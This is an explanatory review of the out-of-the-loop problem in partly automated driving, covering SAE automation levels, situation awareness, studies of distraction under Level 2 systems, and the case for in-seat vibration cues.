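# The out-of-the-loop problem in partly automated driving, and whether in-vehicle cues can restore the driver's situation awareness

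## Automation levels, the driver's loop and situation awareness

When a machine takes over part of a task, the person who used to do it tends to lose track of the situation and then cope badly if the machine fails. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, call this the out-of-the-loop problem. They first observed it in pilots and industrial plant operators. It now concerns drivers too, because some cars steer and control their own speed for long stretches but still depend on a person to step in. One proposed remedy is to keep that person informed while they do something else, for instance through vibration patterns in the seat.

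Suppose a car is driving itself in the right-hand lane of a motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) while the driver plays a game on a phone. A broken-down van blocks the lane 240 metres ahead, eight seconds away. In the lane to the left, another car is approaching from 18 metres behind at about 130 km/h. The driver's car may brake for the van, signal the driver to take over, or do nothing because its sensors have missed the van. Whether the driver should have been playing the game depends on the kind of automation in use.

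### Who watches the road and who acts

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, and most research on the subject uses its numbers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the work between person and system like this:

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the automation fails |
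|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Driver | Driver, who does all the driving anyway |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Does all the driving, under set conditions | System | The person in the driver's seat, on request or after an evident fault in the vehicle |
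| 4 | Does all the driving, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

At Level 2, a driver playing on a phone ought to be watching the road. The system detects only some of what happens there, the driver has to spot the rest, and there may be no warning before the system makes a mistake. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's one-page chart for the public, tells drivers that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". But the levels describe what people are supposed to do, which may not be what they do. Under SAE's definitions, someone who ignores the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. Partial automation is a problem largely because drivers neglect it.

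At Level 3, the driver is free to look away from the road. The system has to detect that it is nearing its limits, issue a takeover request (a signal telling the driver to resume control) and leave enough time for a response. Under the 2021 edition of SAE's taxonomy, it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the driver never responds, the car may stop in its lane. However, some faults, such as a broken suspension part, may not trigger a request, and SAE expects the driver to notice those unprompted. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps this exception, summarising Level 3 as automated driving with human driving needed "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

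At Level 4, by contrast, the car must be able to reach a safe stop without anyone's help. It may still prompt the person in the driver's seat to drive, for example when the motorway ends and the system cannot handle the roads beyond. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a web guide to the same vocabulary, separates trips on which a person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which they must drive if prompted in order to reach their destination. A Level 4 passenger who ignores the prompt is at worst stranded, but one who accepts it starts driving after perhaps an hour of not watching the road, and has as much catching up to do as anyone at Level 3. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) similarly applies its concepts of driver state to Levels 1 to 3, and to higher levels only where a driver can resume manual control.

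The out-of-the-loop problem therefore arises mainly at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 driver can also become inattentive, but still has to control either the steering or the speed.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers long used "out of the loop" loosely. Some meant a driver with hands off the wheel, others a driver whose attention was elsewhere. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, tried to settle the matter on behalf of a working group of academics, officials and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. They reported that even this group of specialists began with fundamental differences about what "the loop" was. The definitions they arrived at rest on two things, physical control of the car and monitoring of the driving situation:

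- **In the loop:** the driver physically controls the car and monitors the situation.
- **On the loop:** the driver does not physically control the car but does monitor the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not they are controlling the car.

Under the last definition, a driver can be out of the loop without any automation, for example when steering by hand while reading a text message. The driver playing on a phone on the motorway is also out of the loop, but could get back on the loop by looking up and monitoring the traffic, without touching the wheel.

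Merat and colleagues count a driver as monitoring only if the driver understands how the situation, including what the automation is currently doing, will develop. Looking at the road alone is not enough. They do not require conscious effort, because an experienced driver on a familiar road can stay in the loop more or less automatically. They also treat the three states as parts of a continuum. For example, a system that steers but passes continuous forces to the driver's hands through the wheel leaves the driver partly in the loop.

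Under these definitions, a driver at SAE Level 2 must stay on the loop, while a Level 3 driver is out of it by design. Merat and colleagues suspected, however, that in practice a Level 3 driver might have to stay on the loop to be ready for a takeover request. Martens and van den Beukel had already argued in *The road to automated driving* (2013) that expecting the driver to stay in the loop is "both unrealistic and unnecessary" where the automation can fully handle the situation.

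The loop itself comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle of sensing a state, acting on it and sensing the result. Driving involves three such cycles, one nested inside another:

- The innermost, or **operational**, loop runs over milliseconds to seconds. It consists of the small corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that hold the car in its lane and at its distance from the car in front.
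- The middle, or **tactical**, loop runs over seconds to minutes. Here the driver notices objects and events and responds with manoeuvres, such as changing lane or crossing a junction.
- The outermost, or **strategic**, loop runs over minutes to hours and covers the choice of destination and route.

In manual driving, the three loops are closely linked. A driver who means to leave at the next exit (strategic) moves right early (tactical) and steers accordingly (operational). Automation separates them. In SAE's scheme, a Level 2 system takes over the operational loop and leaves most of the tactical loop to the driver, while systems from Level 3 upwards handle both. A driver playing on a phone in a Level 2 car is therefore still responsible for noticing other vehicles, but no longer does the lane-keeping that used to require a look at the road every few seconds.

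A driver who takes back control must re-enter the loop at short notice. Getting hands on the wheel is quicker than recovering awareness of the situation. According to Martens and van den Beukel, the driver must regain awareness of the condition of the road, the surrounding traffic, the state of the vehicle and the route ahead.

### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Monitoring, as Merat and colleagues use the term, is close to what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's six levels of automation.

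Level 1 of situation awareness is perception. A driver who looks up from a phone sees a van, a car in the left-hand mirror and the speedometer reading.

Level 2 is comprehension. The driver understands that the van is stopped in their lane, and that the other car is gaining on them and about to fill the space they would need.

Level 3, projection, is foreseeing what happens next. The other car is closing at about six metres a second, so it will draw level in three seconds and be some 18 metres ahead in six. By then the van will be only two seconds away. A driver who foresees this brakes now and moves left behind the passing car. A driver who has reached only Level 1 knows the van is there but may well swerve into the car alongside.

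Each level needs the one before it, and the driver has to keep all three up to date because every fact in the example is stale within seconds. Even a clear cue can leave the driver to work out most of the situation. A buzz on the left side of the seat might alert the driver to a car there, but that doesn't mean it gets the driver to the third level.

Researchers often measure what a driver knows at a given moment with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the late 1980s for work with pilots. They first work out what a person needs to know to do the task well, then write questions about it for each of the three levels of situation awareness. The participant drives in a simulator until, at a moment they cannot predict, the researcher freezes the drive and blanks the screens. The participant then answers the questions from memory, for example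 where the other cars were, which of them was gaining on the participant's car, and which lane would have been free in five seconds. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record of the scene.

Pausing a simulated drive to question the driver produces answers that researchers can check against the actual traffic situation. The method cannot be used in real traffic, which cannot be paused. It also depends on memory, so a driver who could have found the answer with a half-second glance scores the same as one who would never have looked. Participants who know that questions are coming may also watch the road more than they otherwise would.

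There are several other ways to get at the same thing:

- **Eye tracking** records where drivers look and for how long. Merat and colleagues found it the most common approach, because it is easy to use, but a gaze on the van does not prove that the driver has understood the van.
- **Self-rating** asks drivers how aware they felt. People can be confidently wrong about this, and the publications of SA Technologies, Endsley's company, include a 2020 meta-analysis devoted to the divergence between subjective and objective scores.
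- **Response to a hazard** takes late or clumsy braking and steering, compared with manual driving, as a sign that the driver was out of the loop.

The last of these is the closest to what matters in practice, but it can lead to a circular argument. Critics of situation awareness have complained that researchers infer a loss of awareness from a bad response and then use that loss to explain the response. A driver can also respond late for other reasons, such as having a phone in one hand. Merat and colleagues therefore want a measure of monitoring alongside any measure of response, because without one, researchers can't distinguish a slow driver who was on the loop from one who was out of it.

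### Where the idea came from

The phrase "out of the loop" is older than any automated car on sale. Merat and colleagues trace it to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace for an automated aircraft control system that could leave the human controller out of the loop. Meilander did not define the term and evidently did not consider this a problem.

In experiments published in 1979 and 1981, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel compared people who controlled a simulated system by hand with people who watched an autopilot control it. Without warning, they changed how the system responded to the controls. As Merat and colleagues summarise this line of work, pilots who were outside the control loop were slower to detect such changes and recovered less well from them. One likely reason is that people at the controls could feel the change through their hands as well as see its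 effects, while those watching had only the display. Those watching did worse even though watching for such changes was part of their task, which means they were "on the loop" in today's terms.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator then gets no practice at these tasks, because the machine does the routine work that used to build the skill. The operator's job is otherwise to watch the system, which people do badly. Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance to argue that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Emergencies are rarer in a more reliable system, so the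 operator is less prepared to deal with them. Such operators therefore need more training than their predecessors.

Bainbridge also pointed out that it takes time to build up knowledge of a process's state. Operators of manually controlled plants used to come into the control room a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the driver playing on a phone has eight seconds to do so.

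Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tied this problem to situation awareness in an experiment reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose between routes for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Endsley and Kiris varied the program's role across five levels, from no involvement, through advice and decisions that the participant could approve or veto, to full automation. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had kept some control lost less awareness.

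The most important detail for driving is that automation impaired comprehension, Endsley's second level of situation awareness, while people took in the facts about as well as before. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People watching a program decide don't work out what the facts mean, as they would if they had to decide themselves. The experiment used a planning task with no traffic, so the size of the delay is a poor guide to motorway driving, but the finding that comprehension suffered more than perception is harder to dismiss.

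It also suggested automating less as a remedy. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared a range of intermediate levels of automation on a simulated control task. People performed best in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions for them, but they also recovered worse when it failed. Level 2 driving automation makes the same trade-off, because it carries out the steering and braking.

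### Short of information or short of engagement

Endsley and Kiris named several possible sources of the out-of-the-loop problem: lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust, the shift to passive processing, and a change in the feedback that reaches the operator. These need different remedies. If the problem is feedback, the driver lacks information that used to arrive through the hands and eyes, and the car can restore it. If the problem is passivity, restoring information may do little good, because the driver isn't working out what it means. Wickens and Kessel's result fits the feedback explanation rather well, and Endsley and Kiris's result fits the passivity explanation.

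Martens and van den Beukel describe an accident at sea that can be read either way. In 1995 the liner *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, at a cost of two million dollars. The antenna of its satellite navigation had come loose from the receiver, and the display kept showing where the ship should have been on its programmed course. Two small letters on the display indicated the change of mode, but the crew overlooked them and did not check the ship's position by looking outside.

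If the two small letters were to blame, the remedy is a signal that no crew could miss. But if the problem was the hours in which nobody had any reason to work out where the ship was, the next crew may notice the signal and still not understand what it means. Researchers who study automated driving disagree in much the same way about the driver with the phone. Some think the driver lacks information, which the car could supply through the seat while the game continues. Others think the driver is not engaged enough in the driving, because the game already occupies their attention.

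## How drivers lose track of the road while the car drives

Both camps give much the same account of what happens to the driver, though they disagree about what to do next. Drivers no longer have to watch the road to steer, so sooner or later their attention usually wanders. Supervising the car for long stretches also makes them drowsy. Each uneventful trip gives them another reason to rely on the car, and this problem gets worse as the car improves, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The evidence for some parts of this account is much stronger than for others. The best-known part, that people are very bad at keeping watch, is less well supported for driving than its reputation suggests.

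### Steering keeps the eyes on the road

Someone who steers by hand has to look where the car is going. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), a review of the experiments up to that year, cites earlier work showing that a driver needs to check the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds, or every 90 metres at 108 km/h.

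On a bend, drivers look at a point that the car will reach in one to three seconds, follow it for about 0.4 seconds as it comes closer, then look to a new point further on. Vision researchers call these looks guiding fixations, because drivers seem to use them to steer. Now and then drivers look further ahead to check what is coming.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, tested whether the pattern continues when the driver stops steering but the view stays the same. Participants steered round a simulated oval track at 8 metres a second. On other stretches, the simulator replayed each participant's own earlier driving, with the wheel turning by itself. People looked about 2.0 seconds ahead when they steered and 2.17 seconds ahead during the replays, and their eyes still followed points and jumped between them in much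 the same way.

So automation alone doesn't make drivers look away from the road. But Mole and colleagues had told their participants to keep their hands on the wheel, ready to take over, and there was no phone and nothing in the scene but grass and white lines. The result applies to drivers who are trying to stay ready and have nothing else to look at.

Drivers seem to turn to other activities far more when the car steers as well as controlling its speed. Adaptive cruise control keeps the car's speed and its distance from the car in front but leaves the steering to the driver. In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, a 2012 study in a Leeds simulator, Carsten, Lai and colleagues compared it with manual driving and with a system that also steers, and gave participants a choice of entertainment. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers used a DVD player 2.6% of the time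 when driving by hand, 4.0% with adaptive cruise control and 32.5% when the car also steered. They looked at the road 72% of the time when driving by hand and 53% when the car did both.

Real-world trials of adaptive cruise control alone have had less consistent results. In a European trial, drivers were about three times as likely to be doing something else with the system on, while an American trial with 66 drivers found no difference. Still, the jump from 4.0% to 32.5% is hard to explain unless steering kept drivers looking at the road.

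### What drivers do with the spare attention

de Winter and colleagues pooled the experiments to find out how much attention automation frees. By "highly automated driving" they mean any driving in which the car both steers and controls its speed, which mixes systems that the driver must supervise with systems that the driver need not. Most of the work took place in simulators.

In 32 studies, participants rated their own workload after driving. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the average was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% for highly automated driving. Workload was lower in highly automated driving than in manual driving in all 15 studies that compared the two.

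A second set of 12 studies, which partly overlapped with the first, gave drivers a task on a display inside the car, such as comparing figures, to do whenever they felt able to. Drivers completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 2.61 times as many in highly automated driving as when driving manually.

That last figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages nine experiments whose results range from about 155% to 533%, and the highest comes from a study with ten participants. The median is 210%. Six of the nine experiments are also by the same two researchers, Young and Stanton, and Stanton co-wrote the review. "About twice as many" would be a safer summary, though all nine experiments found a difference in the same direction.

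Both measures show how much attention the driver has to spare. They don't measure situation awareness, which depends on where that attention goes. Automation helped drivers notice more when researchers told them to look out for things. Twelve people in a real military vehicle spotted 47% of the barrels, cones and other targets along the route when the vehicle followed its convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves. But drivers noticed less with automation when researchers gave them something to look at inside the car. In one simulator study, participants noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that suddenly appeared at the roadside with automation and 77% in manual driving, although that comparison rests on six people.

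De Winter and colleagues call the first outcome "super situation awareness". The name overstates the result, because spotting a barrel takes only perception, whereas Endsley and Kiris's experiment found that comprehension suffered. A driver could count barrels very well and still not have worked out which car was about to fill the gap to the left.

Drivers often turn to other activities while the car drives. In the 2012 Leeds experiment, participants read a magazine for 9% of the time when the car drove, and never when they drove themselves. They ate 47 times when the car drove, compared with 12 times in manual driving. On an American test track, 12 people spent an hour and a half to two hours in a highly automated car. Ten of them reached into the back of the car, eight ate and six texted or emailed. Only one or two did any of these with adaptive cruise control, but that drive was about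 half as long, so they had less time to get bored.

Boredom seems to be a large part of why drivers lose track of the road. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibration cues for drivers busy with something else, draws on a 2018 review by Cunningham and Regan. They found that drivers turn to other tasks in real cars as well as in simulators, and attributed this to monotony, boredom and the change from driving to passive supervision.

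Daniël Heikoop's experiments show both sides of this in the same people. In the first study in *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning* (Heikoop, 2017), 22 drivers sat in a simulated platoon, a line of cars driving themselves about nine metres apart at 120 km/h. Each took three 40-minute trips. On every trip, Heikoop told them to watch for critical situations and to step in if one arose, although none did. On one trip they also had to press a button whenever they saw a red car. On another they could do as they liked, including read, eat or sleep, as long as they felt able to intervene.

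Drivers given the task of looking for red cars detected 94.7% of the 70 red cars, while drivers who were free to do as they liked detected 39.9%. The lower figure mainly reflects what the free drivers chose to do, so the gap doesn't measure how much awareness drivers lose when nobody makes them watch. Looking for red cars was only one of their options, and only 11 of the 22 took it up, five of them for part of the time. Those 11 must have averaged around 80%, because the other 11 never pressed the button. Drivers who weren't doing the task had no reason to press it, even if they saw a red car. The free drivers' choices varied widely, from keeping watch almost perfectly to ignoring the task altogether.

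### How long people can keep watch

The belief that people make poor monitors goes back to Norman Mackworth's laboratory work in the 1940s. Participants in this kind of experiment sat in an isolated booth and waited for faint, irregular signals. Over two hours, the share of signals that Mackworth's participants missed rose from 16% to 28%. In such experiments, most of the decline in detection comes in the first 15 minutes.

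Heikoop's drivers showed no clear decline over 40 minutes. They pressed the button by mistake, with no red car present, in less than 1% of the intervals where they could have. Heikoop concluded that the old saying about people being poor monitors did not apply to this setting.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the red cars were conspicuous and came along every 34 seconds on average, so the drivers always had something to find. A van stopped in the lane is also conspicuous, but a driver may go months without meeting one. Second, detecting 94.7% of the red cars is good only if misses do little harm. Heikoop points out that the drivers missed 82 red cars in about 15 hours, which would have meant 82 collisions if each had been a hazard.

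Drivers rated the trip with the detection task as more mentally demanding than either of the other trips, and as more frustrating and effortful than the free one. They found the free trip less distressing than the trip on which they had to monitor the road with no extra task. So people can apparently keep watch for half an hour or more when someone gives them a definite thing to look for, but they find it demanding and unpleasant, and on an ordinary journey nobody gives them such a task.

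### What the eyes reveal

If automation lets drivers look away from the road, a camera aimed at the driver's face should show when the driver is out of the loop. Researchers at Leeds have tried this with gaze dispersion, or how widely a driver's gaze spreads around its average direction.

Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, recorded the gaze of 60 drivers, each of whom drove for about 20 minutes by hand and about 20 minutes with Level 2 automation. As long as everyone could see the road, drivers looked around more when they weren't steering. The standard deviation of their horizontal gaze was 8.35 degrees in the automated drive and 6.92 degrees in the manual one.

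Louw and Merat varied how much of the road drivers could see for about a minute and a half at a time. One group of 15 kept a clear view, one saw the road through a light grey fog, one saw only an opaque grey screen, and one saw the same grey screen with quiz questions on it. The quiz narrowed drivers' gaze, as expected. Surprisingly, the drivers facing a blank screen looked from side to side about as widely as those who could see the motorway, though they can't have learned anything about the traffic by doing so. A wide spread of gaze may therefore mean that a driver is checking the mirrors or only looking for something to look at.

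When the view came back, a short tone signalled that the automation was uncertain. Louw and Merat found no difference in gaze over the next three seconds, either between the four groups or between automated and manual driving. However, the interruptions had been short, and the tone had prompted drivers to look. *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, 2017), the thesis that includes this experiment, reports that drivers whom the experiments had taken further out of the loop took longer to resume control in critical events, even though their gaze had returned to normal. Awareness can take much longer than three seconds to rebuild.

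### Looking away, thinking of something else and falling asleep

A driver can also lose track of the road without looking away from it. In *Driver Inattention During Vehicle Automation*, Louw, Kountouriotis and colleagues (2015) trace the loss of awareness to boredom and mind-wandering as well as to tasks that draw the eyes away.

Automation seems to free drivers' eyes far more than their minds. In *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues had about 50 people play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions, in a driving simulator. According to de Winter and colleagues, they played no better when the car drove than when they drove themselves, whereas drivers completed at least twice as many tasks on a display when the car drove. The game interfered with driving in both modes. Without it,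 41 of 50 drivers in the automated car and 42 of 50 in the manual one changed lane before reaching a traffic cone. With it, the numbers fell to 36 and 32.

In a second platooning experiment, Heikoop gave drivers a spoken memory task and asked them to think aloud about the drive. The harder the task, the less they said about things like overtaking. This is consistent with a loss of awareness, but reciting letters also left them less opportunity to talk about anything else.

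In ordinary driving, mental distraction appears to be less dangerous than tasks that occupy the eyes and hands. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) summarizes meta-analyses and recordings of everyday driving as showing that both kinds of distraction make people drive worse, but only the visual and manual kind raises the risk of a crash. *Distracted driving*, an overview by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, is slightly more guarded, describing the link between crashes and handling a phone as consistent and the evidence on talking as mixed.

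This reassurance may not carry over to automated driving. A manual driver who is deep in thought still follows the lane and the car in front, more or less from habit. But a driver supervising an automated car has only to notice and understand what is happening, which is what drivers neglect when their minds wander.

Drivers can also become drowsy, even with no other task competing for their attention. In a 2005 study on a Japanese test track, eight of 30 people fell asleep while riding in a real automated car, even though researchers had warned them that the steering might fail. In a 2003 experiment, 25 participants took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp when the car drove and 1.06 seconds when they drove themselves, and many complained of drowsiness after sessions of only about ten minutes. Other experiments found quicker responses under automation, in one case 1.35 seconds compared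 with 1.97 in manual driving. To explain the conflicting results, de Winter and colleagues suggest that automation frees up attention, which helps drivers who have something to do, while those with nothing to do get sleepy and respond more slowly.

If that is right, a phone game may help keep a driver awake while leaving them unaware of the traffic. A vibrating seat would then have to make that driver aware of what is on the road, whereas it would have to wake a sleeping driver first.

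### How habits change on real roads

Several studies have filmed people driving cars with Level 2 systems on public roads. New users are often careful at first. Virginia Tech's transportation institute (VTTI) analysed two sets of recordings and found that drivers used to these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving by hand, while less experienced drivers were less likely to be distracted with it on.

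The AAA Foundation (2023), the road-safety research arm of the American motoring association AAA, followed drivers for six to eight weeks. At first, the drivers may have paid more attention under partial automation than when driving manually. After six weeks of practice, their attention under automation had dropped significantly, at least on simpler roads.

The most detailed figures come from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reagan and colleagues lent Volvo S90 saloons to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video from motorways and similar roads and noted every moment when a driver was eating, grooming, handling a phone or otherwise using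 eyes and hands for something other than driving. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% of the time | 16.8% | 5.7% (in 1.6 hours of use) | 18.8% (1.0 hours) |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% (2.4 hours) | 24.7% (0.6 hours) |
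| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% (18.0 hours) | 33.7% (7.9 hours) |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction while using it more than tripled within a month. This is weak evidence of growing reliance, because these drivers hardly used the system. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so a few long meals could account for it. Nearly all of the increase was in eating, grooming and similar activities, while their use of phones and the car's own controls fell. In group A, the increase in overall distraction was not statistically significant.

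Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so its figures deserve more weight, and in this group distraction did not increase over time. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, roughly twice as much as when they drove by hand. In the first two weeks, each spell of distraction lasted an average of 19 seconds with Pilot Assist and 10 seconds without. The drivers may have got used to the system within days, which a comparison of two-week periods would miss. They also did more motorway driving than the other groups, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. Any of these could explain why Group C differed from the earlier groups.

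Some drivers also let go of the wheel, though those in group B almost never did. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an earlier report on the ten people in group A, drivers who had got used to the system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. In group C, Reagan and colleagues found that the odds of letting go with Pilot Assist were about 11 times those in manual driving in the first two weeks and 8 times in the last two, but drivers still had their hands off the wheel no more than 2% of the time.

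A companion study followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders to pay attention. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but escalations to sterner warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else, which is one reason to doubt that monitoring drivers' hands keeps their attention on the road.

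All these cars are several years old, and the Volvo recordings date from 2016 to 2019. In the newest analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of recordings of everyday driving. Drivers took up secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when the Level 2 system was on than when it was available but switched off. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer than drivers used to it over tasks involving the dashboard or the centre console.

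Some of the difference between "on" and "off" may come from the road, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and probably do so on easy stretches, where they might have been distracted anyway. The road is unlikely to explain all of the difference, since Reagan and colleagues compared only driving on motorway-type roads and still found group C about twice as distracted with the system on.

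Although experience can make drivers careless, De Winter and colleagues mention a survey in which owners of adaptive cruise control grew more aware of its limits the longer they had it. But drivers can know a system's limits without watching for them, and the recordings show what drivers did.

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) covers a July 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, run by Economist Enterprise and paid for by the brake maker Brembo. Thirty per cent named human misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. These opinions can't show how often misuse happens, but they suggest that some drivers may rely on the car because they expected too much of it before they had driven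 it.

### What simulators exaggerate and miss

The difference in distraction between automated and manual driving is much larger in the simulator than on the road. Carsten and colleagues' participants watched DVDs about 12 times as much when the car drove. In the Volvo study, distraction was at most about two and a half times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The studies used different measures, and their drivers had different ideas of what the car allowed, but part of the reason is surely that a simulator can't hurt anyone and that the researchers had put a DVD player within reach. Drivers on real roads are also often inattentive when they drive by hand, which leaves less room for automation to increase distraction.

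In other ways, simulator studies make drivers look better than they are. Participants know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen, as it often does several times an hour. They also learn quickly from these events, but on a real motorway their first response matters most. In one experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, 16 of 44 participants responded to an automation failure the first time and 36 of 44 the second time. Louw and Merat found a similar effect on gaze when a car ahead braked hard during the automated drive. The horizontal spread of drivers' gaze was 4.03 degrees the first time and 6.83 degrees the second, because they had learned to check the next lane.

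Another problem is that the experiments in de Winter and colleagues' main analysis lasted an hour on average and three hours at most, whereas the habits seen on the road took days or weeks to form. Newcomers seem cautious in their first hour with a real Level 2 car, but are apparently willing to watch a film in their first hour in a simulator.

Two-thirds of those experiments also used simulators that don't move. In a real car, a driver looking at a phone can feel the car start to brake, and drivers in one road study said they valued this because it drew their attention to trouble ahead. A fixed simulator removes that signal, so it may overstate how cut off from the road a distracted driver is. It may also make a vibrating seat seem more useful than it would be in a real car, where the car's movement already gives the driver some of the same information.

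Some simulator results carry over to real roads. Heikoop repeated part of the platooning work on English motorways in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, asking drivers to spot bridges instead of red cars. As in the simulator, their heart rate fell during the drive and their stress ratings stayed roughly constant. Simulators therefore seem a fair guide to how supervising a car feels. They are a poorer guide to how often drivers will stop supervising, for which recordings from real cars are better evidence, though they are few and dated.

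## The case for keeping a busy driver informed by touch

Drivers of automated cars will probably keep reading and playing games regardless of the manual's instructions, and at Level 3 they are allowed to. One group of designers accepts this. In their view, drivers lose track of traffic because their eyes and ears are busy, while their skin is mostly idle and already in contact with the seat. The car could therefore use vibration to keep drivers informed while they read or play. Raymond Kiefer, a safety specialist at General Motors (GM), told Design News that touch is an "underloaded sensory channel" compared with sight and hearing. Kiefer was talking about crash alerts, but the same reasoning applies to routine information about the road.

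Drivers also need time to understand the traffic around them. *Leveraging peripheral interactions to improve drivers’ situation awareness and NDRT efficiency* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard, and another in which they needed at least 20 seconds to judge relative speeds. The driver with the phone is eight seconds from the van, and the right response depends on how fast the car on the left is closing. If the first signal comes only when there is a problem, that driver may not have enough time to catch up. Cues throughout the drive would let the driver catch up gradually over the minutes before.

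Shivam Pandey, whose doctoral research at Rice University is the subject of *Buzz Buzz*, wants a system that keeps a busy driver aware of the road without pulling them away from the secondary task. The second requirement distinguishes this view from its rivals, and a theory of attention developed from the 1980s onwards gives some reason to think touch can meet it.

### Multiple resource theory

Christopher Wickens, of the early autopilot experiments, is also the author of multiple resource theory. It holds that people have several fairly independent mental resources, each of them limited, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. Wickens sorts the resources along four dimensions:

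- Stage of processing: perceiving and thinking share one set of resources, while responding uses another.
- Code: language uses different resources from spatial judgements.
- Sense: sight, hearing and touch each have their own resources.
- Visual channel: focal vision picks out detail at the centre of gaze, while ambient vision takes in the whole field of view.

Suppose the driver is playing a puzzle game on the phone as the other car comes up on the left. The driver's car could announce "vehicle approaching on the left" or vibrate the left side of the seat back.

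| | Phone game | Spoken message | Vibration on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving, thinking and responding | Perceiving and thinking | Perceiving and thinking |
| Code | Mostly spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
| Sense | Sight, plus hearing if the sound is on | Hearing | Touch |
| Visual channel | Focal | None | None |

The vibration avoids both senses the game uses, but unlike the spoken message, it competes with the game for spatial resources. If the game is silent, the theory gives no clear reason to prefer vibration to speech. The case for touch is better when the driver is reading messages or watching a film with dialogue, because a spoken announcement would then compete for language resources and, with the film, for hearing too. Pandey gives a similar example of someone who tries to read a book while listening to the news and does both worse, even though one task uses the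 eyes and the other the ears.

All three columns also share the entry for thinking. Feeling a buzz on the left takes very little effort, but working out that the buzz means a car, that the car is gaining and that the left lane will soon be full takes some of the same capacity as planning the next move in the game. The theory therefore predicts that a busy driver will notice the cue more easily than a light on the dashboard, but not that the driver will understand it without effort. Understanding was what automation impaired in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. If the driver looks up to check, focal vision is also taken away from the game.

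The theory supports some visual cues as well as touch. A strip of light at the edge of the windscreen, for example, could use ambient vision, which the game leaves largely free.

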